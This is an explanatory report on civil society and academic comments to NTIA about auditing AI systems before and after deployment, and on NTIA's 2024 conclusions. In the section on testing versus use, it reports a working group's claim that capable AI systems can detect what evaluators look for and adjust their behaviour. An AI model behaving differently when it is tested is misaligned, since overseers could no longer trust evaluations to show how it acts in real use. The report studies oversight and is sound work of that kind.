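# Civil society and academic arguments to NTIA for continuous AI audits

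## What did NTIA ask, who answered, and what did it conclude?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In April 2023 it asked the public how organisations that build and use artificial intelligence should answer for what their systems do. Several advocacy groups and academic researchers replied that a single check before release is not enough, and that someone should keep examining a system while people use it. They included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the research institute Data & Society, and a group of researchers at Princeton University. Such proposals are often called continuous auditing, but the term can mean an annual audit, a new audit whenever the developer changes the system, or software that constantly monitors the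 system's outputs, and a commenter who wants one of these does not necessarily want the others.

### The request for comment

A request for comment is a notice in which a US agency asks the public questions. NTIA published its notice in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2023), on 13 April 2023, asking 34 questions and setting a deadline of 12 June. The agency promised only a report on AI accountability policy. It proposed no rule and could not have bound AI companies through this inquiry. A regulator, Congress or a state legislature would have to take up anything it recommended.

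NTIA asked partly because lawmakers had already started to require audits. The European Union's Digital Services Act required them for very large online platforms, the EU's draft AI Act called for "conformity assessments" of certain high-risk tools before deployment, and New York City had passed a law requiring bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Yet people agreed little on what an audit should contain, and the notice cites commentators who worried that a narrowly drawn audit creates a "false sense" of assurance.

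Before anyone had filed a comment, NTIA's notice also included a technical argument for examining AI systems again after release. NTIA quoted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, on systems "trained on data that can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", which affects how they function in ways that are hard to understand.

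Most of the 34 questions have little to do with timing. They deal with the purpose of audits, lessons from finance and cybersecurity, record-keeping, trade secrets, cost, and what government should require. In question 16, the most relevant here, NTIA asked at what stage audits should take place, how often, what should decide the frequency, and how an organisation could "operationalize the notion of continuous auditing" and communicate the results. NTIA also raised the problem of uses that a developer cannot foresee (question 15) and asked whether systems, especially riskier ones, should come with a quality certificate on release (question 18).

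NTIA did not define "continuous auditing", so respondents could interpret the phrase in their own way. In its Federal Register notice, NTIA described an audit, in common usage, as an external review at a point in time, but added that both audits and assessments may run continuously.

### Who answered

According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the inquiry drew over 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves and about 175 from organisations or people writing in an institutional capacity. Industry, including trade associations, supplied roughly 48% of the institutional comments, nonprofit advocacy groups 37%, and academic and other research bodies 15%. That is about 84, 65 and 26 comments, so advocates and researchers together slightly outnumbered industry. The comparison has limited significance, since a trade association may represent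 hundreds of firms in one filing.

The individual comments are less relevant to audits than their number suggests. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (2024), NTIA's official answer to the inquiry, with Goodman as principal author, reports that about 47% of individual commenters were alarmed that generative AI was taking in copyrighted works without consent, payment or attribution. NTIA largely left copyright aside because other federal offices were already working on it. Other individuals feared malicious use, or doubted the credibility of the people building AI and making policy for it. The debate about when and how often to audit is therefore mostly among the 175 institutions.

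The record shows only roughly how widely any view was held. Goodman attributes the shared positions to a "significant plurality (if not majority)" and supports phrases like "many commenters" with examples in footnotes, not a tally. A reader can identify some supporters of lifecycle accountability, for instance, but can't tell whether there were twenty or a hundred.

### Audit, impact assessment and certification

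NTIA noted in its Federal Register notice that official and academic documents use "audit" and "assessment" in various ways and without standard definitions, though "assessment" often means an organisation's review of its own system and "audit" a review by outsiders. The Princeton researchers similarly commented that the field has no consensus on how to use these words. This matters because very different amounts of work could satisfy a law that requires "an audit" without defining the word.

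Data & Society's definitions distinguish the activities by the question each one answers, regardless of who does the work. As an example, suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applications and passes the high scorers on to interview.

An audit tests whether a system works as claimed or meets a stated standard. For the hiring tool, the standard might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law for spotting disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not it is intended. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects each group by the rate for the most-selected group. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.7, which is below 0.8, so the tool fails. The Federal Register notice cites a real audit in which Christo Wilson and colleagues examined a hiring tool's claimed compliance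 with the rule. An audit is independent when someone other than the system's developer or user carries it out, although it still matters who chose the auditor and who pays.

An impact assessment is a study of how a system affects the people, communities or environment around it. Here the investigator would ask whether the tool lowers scores for gaps in employment, which carers and people who have been ill are likely to have, whether some people have stopped applying, and whether a rejected applicant can get a person to review the decision. The assessment may not produce a single number, and a tool that comfortably passes the four-fifths test could still do badly in it.

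Certification is a public statement. Goodman uses Data & Society's definition, in which an outside body with no stake in the system declares that the system meets criteria fixed in advance. Goodman points out that the certifier needs an independent evaluation, so certification requires something like an audit and cannot replace it. The hiring tool's vendor would show the certificate to prospective customers. The certificate's value depends on the criteria behind it, and customers may learn little about this year's version from a certificate for last year's.

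### Developers, deployers and drift

In this example the vendor is the developer, which builds the model or system, and the employer is the deployer, which uses it. Each has information the other lacks: the vendor knows how it designed the tool, and the employer knows who applied and where it set the passing score. The Federal Register notice describes two problems this can cause. A developer who trains a tool on a customer's data may not know how the customer collected it, and the customer may use the tool for something the developer never intended. The roles can also merge. Goodman treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purposes) as a developer of the resulting system.

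Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because its inputs or surroundings no longer match those it was built and tested on. It can happen without any change to the software. For example, suppose the vendor trained the tool on applications that people wrote themselves, and two years later most applicants use a chatbot. Phrasing that used to distinguish strong candidates from weak ones may no longer do so. An audit done at launch would still accurately describe how the tool performed then, but it may not describe how the tool performs now.

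A developer knows when it updates a system, so a rule could tie a new audit to that date. Drift has no such date, and catching it takes post-deployment monitoring, meaning regular or constant checking of a system in use. A yearly audit might also catch drift, but up to a year late.

### What NTIA concluded in March 2024

NTIA published its conclusions on 27 March 2024. Its summary called for more transparency about AI systems, independent evaluation of them, and consequences for those who impose unacceptable risks or make unfounded claims (NTIA, 2024). Goodman presents these as a chain in which information makes evaluation possible and evaluation gives courts, regulators and customers something to act on, so that disclosure alone does not make anyone accountable.

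NTIA made eight recommendations, which Nextgov's *NTIA's latest policy recommendations look to improve AI accountability* (2024) sorted, as NTIA had, into guidance, support and regulatory requirements. Under guidance, NTIA wanted federal agencies to work on guidelines for audits and auditors, standard disclosures, and how liability rules apply to AI. Under support, it recommended money, staff and tools for independent evaluators, and more research on testing methods. Under regulatory requirements, it called for independent evaluation of high-risk systems, stronger federal capacity to deal with risks that cut across sectors, and conditions on government contractors and grantees.

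NTIA agreed with the advocates' basic premise that AI systems need checking after release. Goodman accepts that "not all risks can be identified pre-deployment", that deployers may alter a model for better or worse, and that they may use it in unintended ways. According to the report, many commenters wanted accountability throughout a system's lifecycle, with each party's responsibility based on its role. NTIA agreed that developers and deployers share responsibility, and wanted developers to tell deployers a system's intended uses and deployers to report its actual effects back.

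NTIA's resulting recommendations are harder to determine because the wording is firmer in some parts of the report than in others.

In the chapter on evaluation, Goodman calls independent audits "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and recommends that government require them for designated high-risk systems where regulators have the authority. The formal recommendation is that agencies "require as needed" independent evaluations and regulatory inspections. But according to the text beneath it, requiring audits of all high-risk systems may not yet be feasible because AI auditing is still immature, and some requirements may have to start late.

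Industry commenters had cited that same immaturity in arguing against any mandate. NTIA replied that a mandate would help auditing mature, which is plausible, though the report offers little evidence on how quickly that would happen. "High-risk" here means likely to harm rights or safety, judged by how and where someone uses the system, so a hiring tool is a likely candidate. NTIA also recommends that auditors disclose the criteria by which they count as independent, but it does not settle who should pay them, an issue where Data & Society had warned of conflicts of interest.

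NTIA makes its strongest statement on evaluation after release in the executive summary, where it says some models and systems should undergo mandatory evaluation or certification both before release and "on an ongoing basis". In the detailed recommendation, it calls only for "additional consideration" of whether to require "periodic claim substantiation for deployed AI systems". Claim substantiation means producing evidence that a system does what its maker or user says it does. It is narrower than a full audit because a vendor that makes few claims has little to prove. Goodman says elsewhere that audits should apply substantive criteria regardless of what the company has claimed.

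Goodman's list of what an audit should cover includes a more workable form of continuing oversight. One item is whether the organisation has adequate controls "to ensure periodic monitoring and review of the system's operation". The company would monitor the system, and the auditor would check from time to time that it was doing so. This is cheaper than stationing an outsider inside every deployment, but it leaves the daily monitoring to the company.

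NTIA was most cautious about certification before release. Goodman thinks a rigorous, independent voluntary scheme could help buyers, but that requiring certification of all AI is impractical. Some commenters strongly supported licensing, or at least deep review, of high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Others objected that licences would protect the companies already in the market. NTIA again asked only for "additional consideration" for certain high-risk systems and for sectors such as health care and finance.

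NTIA did not specify in its recommendations how often audits should take place. It used the words "periodic" and "ongoing" but gave no interval or trigger, such as a major update. NTIA had asked about frequency directly and had possible answers to consider. Goodman describes the yearly independent audits that the Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms, and cites a comment from Resolution Economics in favour of an audit every time an algorithm receives a major update. The omission is defensible, because the right interval for a hiring tool is unlikely to be right for a self-driving car, and NTIA expected requirements to differ by sector. But the wording is vague enough that supporters of annual audits and supporters of constant monitoring could both believe NTIA agreed with them.

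### How people received it

NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, called for audits more plainly than the agency did in writing. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that he told journalists the government "ought to require independent audits of the highest risk AI systems", for example those that directly affect physical safety or health. He compared them to the financial audits of public companies, which makes AI auditing sound more established than it is. Financial auditors work from broadly accepted accounting rules, whereas Goodman calls the lack of agreed technical standards for evaluating AI a barrier. Public companies also undergo audits every year, but NTIA did not propose annual audits for AI.

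Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had also commented in the inquiry, opposed NTIA's call for independent audits. In a statement in ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar argued that American businesses should hire developers and engineers, "not divert those resources to hiring more auditors and lawyers". Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks, arguing that they adapt better to a rapidly changing technology. Advocates of repeated audits cite the same rapid change as a reason to keep auditing.

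NTIA could only make recommendations, and more than two years later outside assessment of AI was still largely at the proposal stage. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for such assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) says that safety claims about AI systems "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors".

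## Why did commenters say a check before release is not enough?

Commenters gave different reasons for thinking that a check before release will miss some risks, a view NTIA came to share. Some argued that AI systems change after the test, and others that people use them in conditions the test did not reproduce. Data & Society argued that some harms are visible only to the people they affect. These arguments don't depend on one another, and they call for different kinds of later checks.

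### Systems change after the test

A test result describes how one version of a system performed on one set of inputs, so it can become outdated when the system is updated or its inputs change over time.

EPIC said in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023) that the quality certificates NTIA asked about in question 18 might lead consumers to think a system is free of risk. EPIC wanted an independent body to test systems regularly, which elsewhere in the comment means yearly audits. But it warned that a passed test is "not a clean bill of health" because AI systems change often and produce unexpected outputs.

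Frequent changes and unexpected outputs are separate problems. Changes make earlier test results outdated. Unexpected outputs would be a concern even if the system never changed, because no test covers every input, so repeated tests can miss them too.

EPIC recommends monitoring systems regularly for drift, but does not develop an argument about it. The recommendation appears in a long list of practices drawn from NIST's risk management guidance. EPIC clearly approved of the list, but this item describes an organisation monitoring its own system, which is very different from an independent audit.

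In their comment *Before the National Telecommunication and Information*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2023), researchers at Boston University and the University of Chicago, argued that developers should state before release what a system is for and how well it performs, with evidence that outsiders can check. Since changes "may well have adverse and unexpected side effects", the developer should also show after every change, even a repair, that the whole system still meets its specification. In their view, testing only the altered part is not enough. For example, a vendor that stops its hiring tool from penalising gaps in employment might alter how the tool scores part-time work without noticing.

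Canetti and colleagues also wanted vendors to let ordinary users and outside researchers monitor deployed systems, which could catch problems that no update causes.

### A hiring tool that passes, then fails

An accurate test can go out of date even if the software stays the same. In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B at release. A year later, the employer is recruiting in different places, so different people apply, and the same model screens another 500 from each group.

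| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 200 of 500 (40%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 0.34/0.40 = 0.85 |
| A year later | 210 of 500 (42%) | 145 of 500 (29%) | 0.29/0.42 = 0.69 |

The tool passes the four-fifths rule at release, because its ratio of 0.85 is above 0.8, but fails it a year later. The launch audit was correct and the model's code is identical to the audited version, so an auditor can find the failure only by calculating the new selection rates from the employer's records. Nobody in the example chose to disadvantage group B. EPIC urged NTIA to focus on disparate impact because it feared that people might take the word "bias" to imply intent.

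Neither ratio settles whether the employer broke the law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. Smaller differences can also be evidence of adverse impact if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

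Courts use significance tests as well as the four-fifths rule, and the two often disagree. In the example, with 500 applicants in each group, the gap of six percentage points at launch is almost exactly at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so a tool that passed the four-fifths rule could still face a challenge. The later gap of 13 points is far beyond that threshold. In a small sample, a tool can fail the rule because of a single decision. If it selects 4 of 10 people from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails, although one different decision would have made the rates equal. An employer can also defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that the job requires it.

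### The test differs from the use

A system can behave differently in use than in testing if the test conditions were unlike those of actual use, even if the system and its inputs never change. Adler, Jain and colleagues (2023), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology in *CDT comments to NTIA on AI Accountability*, called audits before deployment "not sufficient" because they may not capture how a system behaves in the particular contexts where people use it. As evidence, they cite a 2008 book on dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later processes. They wanted further audits of systems as they interact with real consumers.

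Princeton CITP (2023), the comment from researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argued that an assessor cannot judge a whole AI system by examining one element, because its effects come from data, models and people interacting inside an institution. One employer might treat the hiring tool's score as one opinion among several, while another automatically rejects everyone below a cutoff, so the same model can have different consequences for applicants. The researchers accepted that a developer can catch some problems early, but thought others "may only emerge through seeing how the system operates in practice".

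However, some of the failures that Princeton CITP describes call for better testing before release rather than later checks. One is data leakage, in which developers evaluate a model on data they also used to train it, which inflates its score. The researchers found that leakage affected hundreds of papers across dozens of disciplines. A properly designed pre-release test would avoid it. The researchers also criticised tools that make decisions about individuals by predicting their futures from unreliable science, and offered questions for developers to answer before deploying one.

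The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), written by people from several sectors and disciplines, compared checks after deployment to environmental monitoring. A regulator that approves a factory's design still samples the river downstream. The group wanted these checks to detect second-order effects as well as direct harms. With the hiring tool, for example, applicants might learn which phrases score well and write for the software.

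The AI Policy and Governance Working Group also wrote that highly capable systems can increasingly detect what evaluators are looking for and adjust their behaviour. If that is right, good laboratory results may reveal little about how a system behaves in ordinary use. Repeating the same laboratory test every year would not help much, but observing the system in ordinary use might.

Canetti and colleagues cited research that one of them, Mark Crovella, did with Spinelli. It found that YouTube's recommendations typically led users away from reliable sources and towards extreme or unreliable content. The effect was stronger for users who tried to protect their privacy. It depended on how people behaved and how the platform responded, so it would be hard to predict from the software alone. The researchers could not extend the work because YouTube blocked them from running automated experiments.

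*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) points out that clinicians and members of the public adapt their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. Their questions can therefore become less like those in the test, even if the test was realistic at first.

### Harms that only the people affected can see

Data & Society's *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration's Request for Comment* (2023) focuses more on who looks for harm. It argues that an algorithm's impact is what it does in the world, so a method that never engages with the world will miss much of that impact. A checklist or closed questionnaire for developers does little to uncover harms that its writers had not thought of. Harm therefore has to be "assessed from the ground up", beginning with what people say has happened to them. Data & Society expected industry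 to capture the process if those people had no way to describe their experience.

People can report an experience only after they have had it. Data & Society adds that early assessments can overestimate or underestimate the scope and severity of what happens after deployment. A developer could still consult affected people before release, and Data & Society wanted public consultation, so the need to hear from them does not prove that the check must come after release.

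The Center for Democracy and Technology's comment describes a case that illustrates the limits of a check before release, although the comment uses it to show that AI causes harm, not to argue about timing. Many American schools use AI software to scan students' messages and documents. Adler and colleagues cite research in which 44% of teachers said that police had contacted students over behaviour the software flagged. Among LGBTQI+ students, 29% said that they or a student they knew had been outed because of the monitoring, meaning that their sexual orientation or gender identity was disclosed without consent. Several students may have reported the same incident, so 29% is not the share who were outed themselves. Still, a test of how accurately the software flags dangerous messages would not have revealed either problem.

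Adler and colleagues describe a weakness in relying on the people affected. Job seekers may not know that an employer used AI, or how it treated similar candidates. In the invented example, a rejected applicant from group B knows only about their own rejection and cannot see the ratio of 0.69, because calculating it takes data on everyone who applied. But such statistics will not reveal that applicants found the process humiliating or stopped applying. Software that constantly monitors outputs would not meet Data & Society's objection either, if it looks only for harms on a fixed list.

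### How much do deployed systems change?

The commenters mostly reason from general premises and offer few measurements of change in deployed systems, but later studies provide some. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint is the online connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a language model.

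To test for changes, the researchers sent a model the single letter "x", asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages from different periods and checked whether chance could explain the difference. The method can detect a single step of further training.

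Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, about 15% of the total, across seven providers, so customers cannot assume that a model stays the same. But the method detects any systematic difference, including one caused by new hardware, and does not show whether the system became more harmful. Of the 37 changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. The study is therefore better evidence about hosting companies than about the closed models of the largest AI developers.

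Some changes after release have mattered. The same researchers describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. No evaluation of Grok at launch could have covered instructions added later.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a published evaluation still applies. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers and seven companies that host models. Seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model now answering requests is the one that was evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, has served several versions of its model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024,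 though its changelog records an upgrade. The study measured disclosure, so it cannot show how often providers make undisclosed changes.

Evidence from medicine suggests that drift occurs but is not always harmful. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses to decide which chronic patients nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a shift in the results of one blood test. The model had not changed, but laboratories had begun using a new test kit after March that gave different readings. The alarm was correct, but the practical danger was small because the blood test had little influence on the model's predictions.

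Another medical system, a COVID-19 diagnostic tool, stayed fairly steady over 19 weeks of use, according to the review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*. Its score for telling patients with the disease from those without it averaged about 0.70 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score did not steadily decline, but 19 weeks is a short period and 0.70 is a modest score.

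Vela and colleagues found that performance fell over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, a much more alarming figure that advocates of monitoring can cite. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions against reading this as the share of deployed pathology tools that will get worse, and calls degradation a potential risk, not an inevitable one. The measurements are a good reason to check whether a particular system has changed, without assuming that it has deteriorated.

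### The case for checking early

A serious disadvantage of later checks is that the system is harder to change by then. An employer may have reorganised its recruitment around a hiring tool, and the tool may already have rejected thousands of people. Data & Society wanted accountability rules to make developers think about impacts while problems are still easy to correct, and wanted reviews to happen when they can affect the design. It warned that organisations may carry out privacy impact assessments at any point before launch, and that critics worry the results arrive too late to alter anything. By that reasoning, a check just before release may also be too late.

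Some problems are also easier to find where they originate. Adler and colleagues recommended auditing training data for past discrimination before the data is used to build the system, and checking whether the development team has the people and procedures to catch mistakes. An auditor who sees only the finished product's outputs may detect a disparity but be unable to identify its cause or fix it.

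Several AI safety groups emphasised early checks because they worried that, with dangerous capabilities, waiting for evidence of harm could mean waiting for a disaster. Goodman cites the Center for AI Safety's proposal that the most advanced models should need certification of information security, safety culture and technical safety before release. SaferAI wanted developers to assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

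The Alignment Research Center (ARC) started from much the same premise as the Princeton researchers, that actual use can differ from intended use, but its remedy was a much harsher test before release. Goodman reports that ARC thought it insufficient to test a system only under the terms of its intended deployment. Evaluators should attack it as a determined outsider would, with specialised tools and the ability to train it further. This works best for dangers that testers can imagine and provoke. It would not help with the hiring tool, whose problem came from people who applied after the tool was released.

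Most commenters discussed here wanted checks both before and after release. EPIC opposed deploying any system without rigorous testing first. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group asked for evaluation at both stages, and Canetti and colleagues proposed combining developers' claims before release with continuing monitoring afterwards. Data & Society thought reviews before and after deployment should work together. *NTIA Request for Comment* (2023), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), called for mandatory assessments, audits and certifications throughout a system's lifecycle. ARC also recognised that a system's risks change once people deploy it.

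## What did they ask for, and where did they disagree?

Commenters who wanted checks after release still had to specify how often they should happen, who should do them, who should see the results and what an injured person could do with those results. EPIC was the most specific about frequency, while others tied checks to events or named no interval. Some of the groups' usual allies doubted that audits should have such a central role, and business groups opposed making them mandatory.

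### The demands

EPIC wanted yearly validation studies, which test whether a system's results mean what its user takes them to mean, and yearly audits of accuracy, bias and disparate impact. Together, these were one of seven things a business would have to disclose about any automated system it uses to make or inform decisions about individuals. The others include the system's purpose, its inputs and logic, and what it can do beyond its intended use. EPIC had proposed the list to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, in 2022.

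EPIC placed the duty on whoever is ultimately responsible for deployment, however sensitive the use. It argued that an employer that buys a biased hiring tool should answer for it, because the employer chose the tool and decided to defer to it. EPIC expected employers to respond by writing responsibilities into their contracts with vendors. It also favoured regulating vendors directly, because a vendor's repair reaches all its customers. It did not say who would commission the audit when both parties have a duty. EPIC would also require government agencies to publish yearly audits and impact assessments, since taxpayers fund their systems and people cannot avoid the decisions.

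Data & Society proposed tying assessments to "catalyzing events" instead of a fixed schedule. It based the idea on the National Environmental Policy Act, under which federal funding for a development can trigger an environmental assessment. For AI, it suggested two triggers, a developer's internal evaluation of a model and the integration of that model into a system with a specific use. Both happen early, when the design can still change, and neither would occur when a deployed system drifts. Data & Society also wanted reviews after deployment, including audits by outside researchers and investigations of harm already done, but it did not say what would trigger them.

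The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2023), a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, wrote with the American Civil Liberties Union and others that companies should have to show a system is safe and fair before using it for anything consequential. It asked for independent evaluation and field testing. It also recommended the National Fair Housing Alliance's auditing framework, which covers a model from before its development through monitoring in use, but did not say how often audits should take place.

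Schwartz and Brookman (2023), in *Comments of Consumer Reports*, wanted companies to send risk assessments to regulators "on an ongoing basis". "Ongoing" here describes the delivery of documents, not constant testing. They were reacting to state privacy laws. Nine of the eleven comprehensive laws at the time required some form of assessment, but a company had to produce it only if a regulator investigated, and the public could not see it. Schwartz and Brookman admitted that no regulator was likely to have the staff to monitor the assessments closely, so they wanted the public to read them too.

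Conner, Shahi and colleagues (2023), writing for the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, mentioned an annual audit only as an example of what a developer might need to keep a certificate of trustworthiness.

| | Timing | Who checks | Publication | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Every year | Independent third parties | Mandatory disclosures | Mainly through enforcement agencies |
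| Data & Society | At defined events, before and after deployment | Developers, hired auditors and outside researchers | Documents go to a federal agency, with public access | Affected communities can go to court |
| The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Before use and in the field, no interval | Independent evaluators | Notice and explanation for individuals | A person can review the decision |
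| Schwartz and Brookman | Regular reports to regulators | Internal teams and independent third parties | A detailed version and a short public one | Individuals can contest decisions and sue |

### What the timing changes

Suppose an employer audits its hiring tool every January, and the tool starts to disadvantage group B at the end of February. If 100 people apply each month, 1,000 will apply in the ten months before the next audit. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day of the year, it remains in place for an average of six months with yearly audits and about six weeks with quarterly audits.

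An audit at every major update would quickly catch a fault caused by that update, but a fault caused by drift could last for years.

Constant monitoring detects faults faster, but it needs data. In the earlier example, the tool came to select 42% of group A and 29% of group B. That gap becomes statistically significant at the usual 5% level after about 100 applicants from each group, which takes two months if 50 from each group apply per month. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the employer tests each month's applicants separately at the 5% level, an even-handed tool has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but take longer to detect real faults.

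A yearly audit can still give affected applicants something to act on if the auditor has the whole year's records, because the auditor can then work out roughly when the gap opened and whom it affected. An auditor who only tests the current version on sample data cannot work this out.

Schwartz and Brookman pointed out that constant checking can get in the way of improving a system if every step has to be documented. Conner and colleagues thought that companies cope best with clear requirements spread predictably over a product's life, and worst with sudden demands for massive disclosures. By that reasoning, companies may find an audit on a fixed date each year easier to manage than one triggered unpredictably.

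### Redress and a say for affected people

Finding a fault does not by itself help the applicants it has already harmed. Data & Society proposed that developers submit their assessments to a federal agency. The agency would require consultation with the people a system might affect, make developers address harms that a change in design or deployment could reduce, and publish parts of the documents. Communities could then argue in court that a company had not followed the process properly. That is narrower than a claim for compensation, though Data & Society also asked for "swift and accessible" routes to redress. It pointed out that trade secrets, and people's tendency to trust automated decisions, make it hard for victims to prove harm. Published audits would give them some of the evidence they lack.

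The Leadership Conference wanted an explanation clear enough for a person to judge whether a decision was fair and whether to challenge it. It added that nobody should use a system to inform a decision if they cannot explain how the system informs it. Read literally, this rule could exclude many language models from use in hiring or lending.

Schwartz and Brookman treated individual rights as separate from audits. They said people should know when a company is using AI on them, learn why it produced a result, contest that result and, where appropriate, opt out or ask for a human decision. They also wanted regulators to consider banning some uses. They argued that audits can't make a tool acceptable if its existence threatens people's privacy or civil rights, as they thought remote biometric identification by police might.

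EPIC said much less about individual recourse. It thought the burden of dealing with harmful systems should fall on the companies that create and use them, because those companies are far better able to bear it than the millions of people affected.

### Allies who doubted audits

Some of the sharpest criticism of audits came from people who wanted stricter control of AI companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argued in its 2023 landscape report that audits were displacing more fundamental reforms. In other groups' comments to NTIA, Conner and colleagues quoted the institute's view that audits and access to company data should not be the "primary policy response" to harmful AI, and Schwartz and Brookman cited the same report.

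AI Now mainly argues that an audit requirement regulates procedure. Unlike a ban, it doesn't limit what a company may do, and a rich company can treat the added step as a cost of doing business. Auditors also tend to take a system's purpose for granted. They might confirm that software for monitoring workers is accurate and treats every group alike, without asking whether the employer should monitor workers that way. More frequent audits would not help, because the auditor would ask the same limited question each time.

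AI Now also noted that Microsoft, Google, Meta and others had launched their own auditing tools, and that industry had welcomed voluntary frameworks. This suggests that companies will try to shape the audit method. AI Now gave the example of Deloitte, which proposed using its own methodology for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act because the law did not specify one. Industry support is only weak evidence that audits are ineffective, since a company may support a measure because it is cheap and useful.

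AI Now disagreed more directly with Data & Society, which relied on affected people taking part to prevent industry capture. AI Now worried that this would place the work on the researchers and communities with the fewest resources, and would give companies legitimacy without giving communities real control. They would have to do that work every year if audits were yearly. Data & Society's proposal partly answers the concern about control, because an agency could force a developer to act on what participants reported, but communities would not hold that power themselves. Data & Society also asked the government to fund research on how to involve people, which suggests that it did not consider the method settled.

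AI Now saw value in some audits. It credited investigations by journalists and academics with drawing attention to harm, and wanted legal protection for them. It preferred inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company has broken a clear rule, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms. Regulators can also consider other evidence in these cases, including testimony from executives. But such an inspection usually starts with a suspicion, so it would shorten the ten-month delay only if somebody had already noticed the fault.

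The objection is strongest for large platforms. AI Now cited Cathy O'Neil, founder of one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, who refused to consider auditing Facebook because its harms were too diffuse to fit any simple template. A hiring tool is easier to audit because it makes one kind of decision and there is an established legal standard to judge it by. Even here AI Now conceded little. It called bias testing the most mature kind of audit but also the one with the most glaring deficiencies, because the tests take place in laboratory-like conditions and reduce fairness to numbers.

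### Symbolic compliance and captive auditors

EPIC shared much of AI Now's worry. It cited the legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman in warning that ambiguous privacy rules had led to compliance that was often "merely symbolic". Companies interpret their own obligations, complete risk assessments and write policies, and the paperwork then helps shield them from liability.

EPIC wanted to keep audits but base them on a standard of substantive protection against discrimination. An auditor would have to check whether a tool actually disadvantages a protected group, whereas under a procedural standard the auditor might check whether the employer has a bias policy and followed it. This brings EPIC fairly close to AI Now, since both wanted harm clearly defined before audits begin. They disagreed about whether routine audits could apply such a definition well, and about how much of the policy effort should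 go to audits.

Even a better standard achieves little if companies face no consequences for failing to meet it. Schwartz and Brookman complained that most state privacy laws let companies decide for themselves whether the benefits of their data processing outweigh the harms. They wanted companies to be required to change their practices when a review finds a deficiency.

Data & Society warned that formally independent auditors can come to depend on a good reputation with industry, or with regulators friendly to it, and soften their conclusions. Yearly audits could make this worse, because each client might hire the auditor again the next year. Data & Society suggested paying for audits in some other way, or pooling resources, but did not develop either idea.

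For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in AI auditing or related work and interviewed industry leaders. They distinguish first-party audits by a company's own staff, second-party audits by contractors, and third-party audits by people with no contract with the company. By these definitions, EPIC's demand for "independent, third-party" reports would rule out any auditor the company hires, although EPIC may not have meant the phrase so strictly.

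Two of their cases involve hiring tools. NTIA's notice cited an audit by Wilson and colleagues of a tool made by pymetrics, which funded the study and had employees among its co-authors. Other researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the study as a third-party audit. Critics faulted HireVue, another vendor, for misrepresenting an audit's results and for making readers sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the report. The pymetrics audit, however, was published in full, so outsiders could judge its method.

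### The case against mandatory audits

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *NTIA AI Accountability 6 12 23* (2023), opposed any requirement for third-party audits, arguing that the field still lacked standards and enough practitioners. It preferred existing law and NIST's voluntary risk management framework. The Chamber did want companies to check their own systems throughout the lifecycle, with each sector deciding how often.

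The Chamber also wanted any law on algorithmic bias to include a defence for companies that test their own systems and take steps to fix the problems they find. This is reasonable, since a company may avoid testing if it fears that a claimant will use the results in court. But the defence could also become the kind of shield that Waldman described. That would depend largely on whether courts required evidence that the disparity had shrunk or only evidence of effort.

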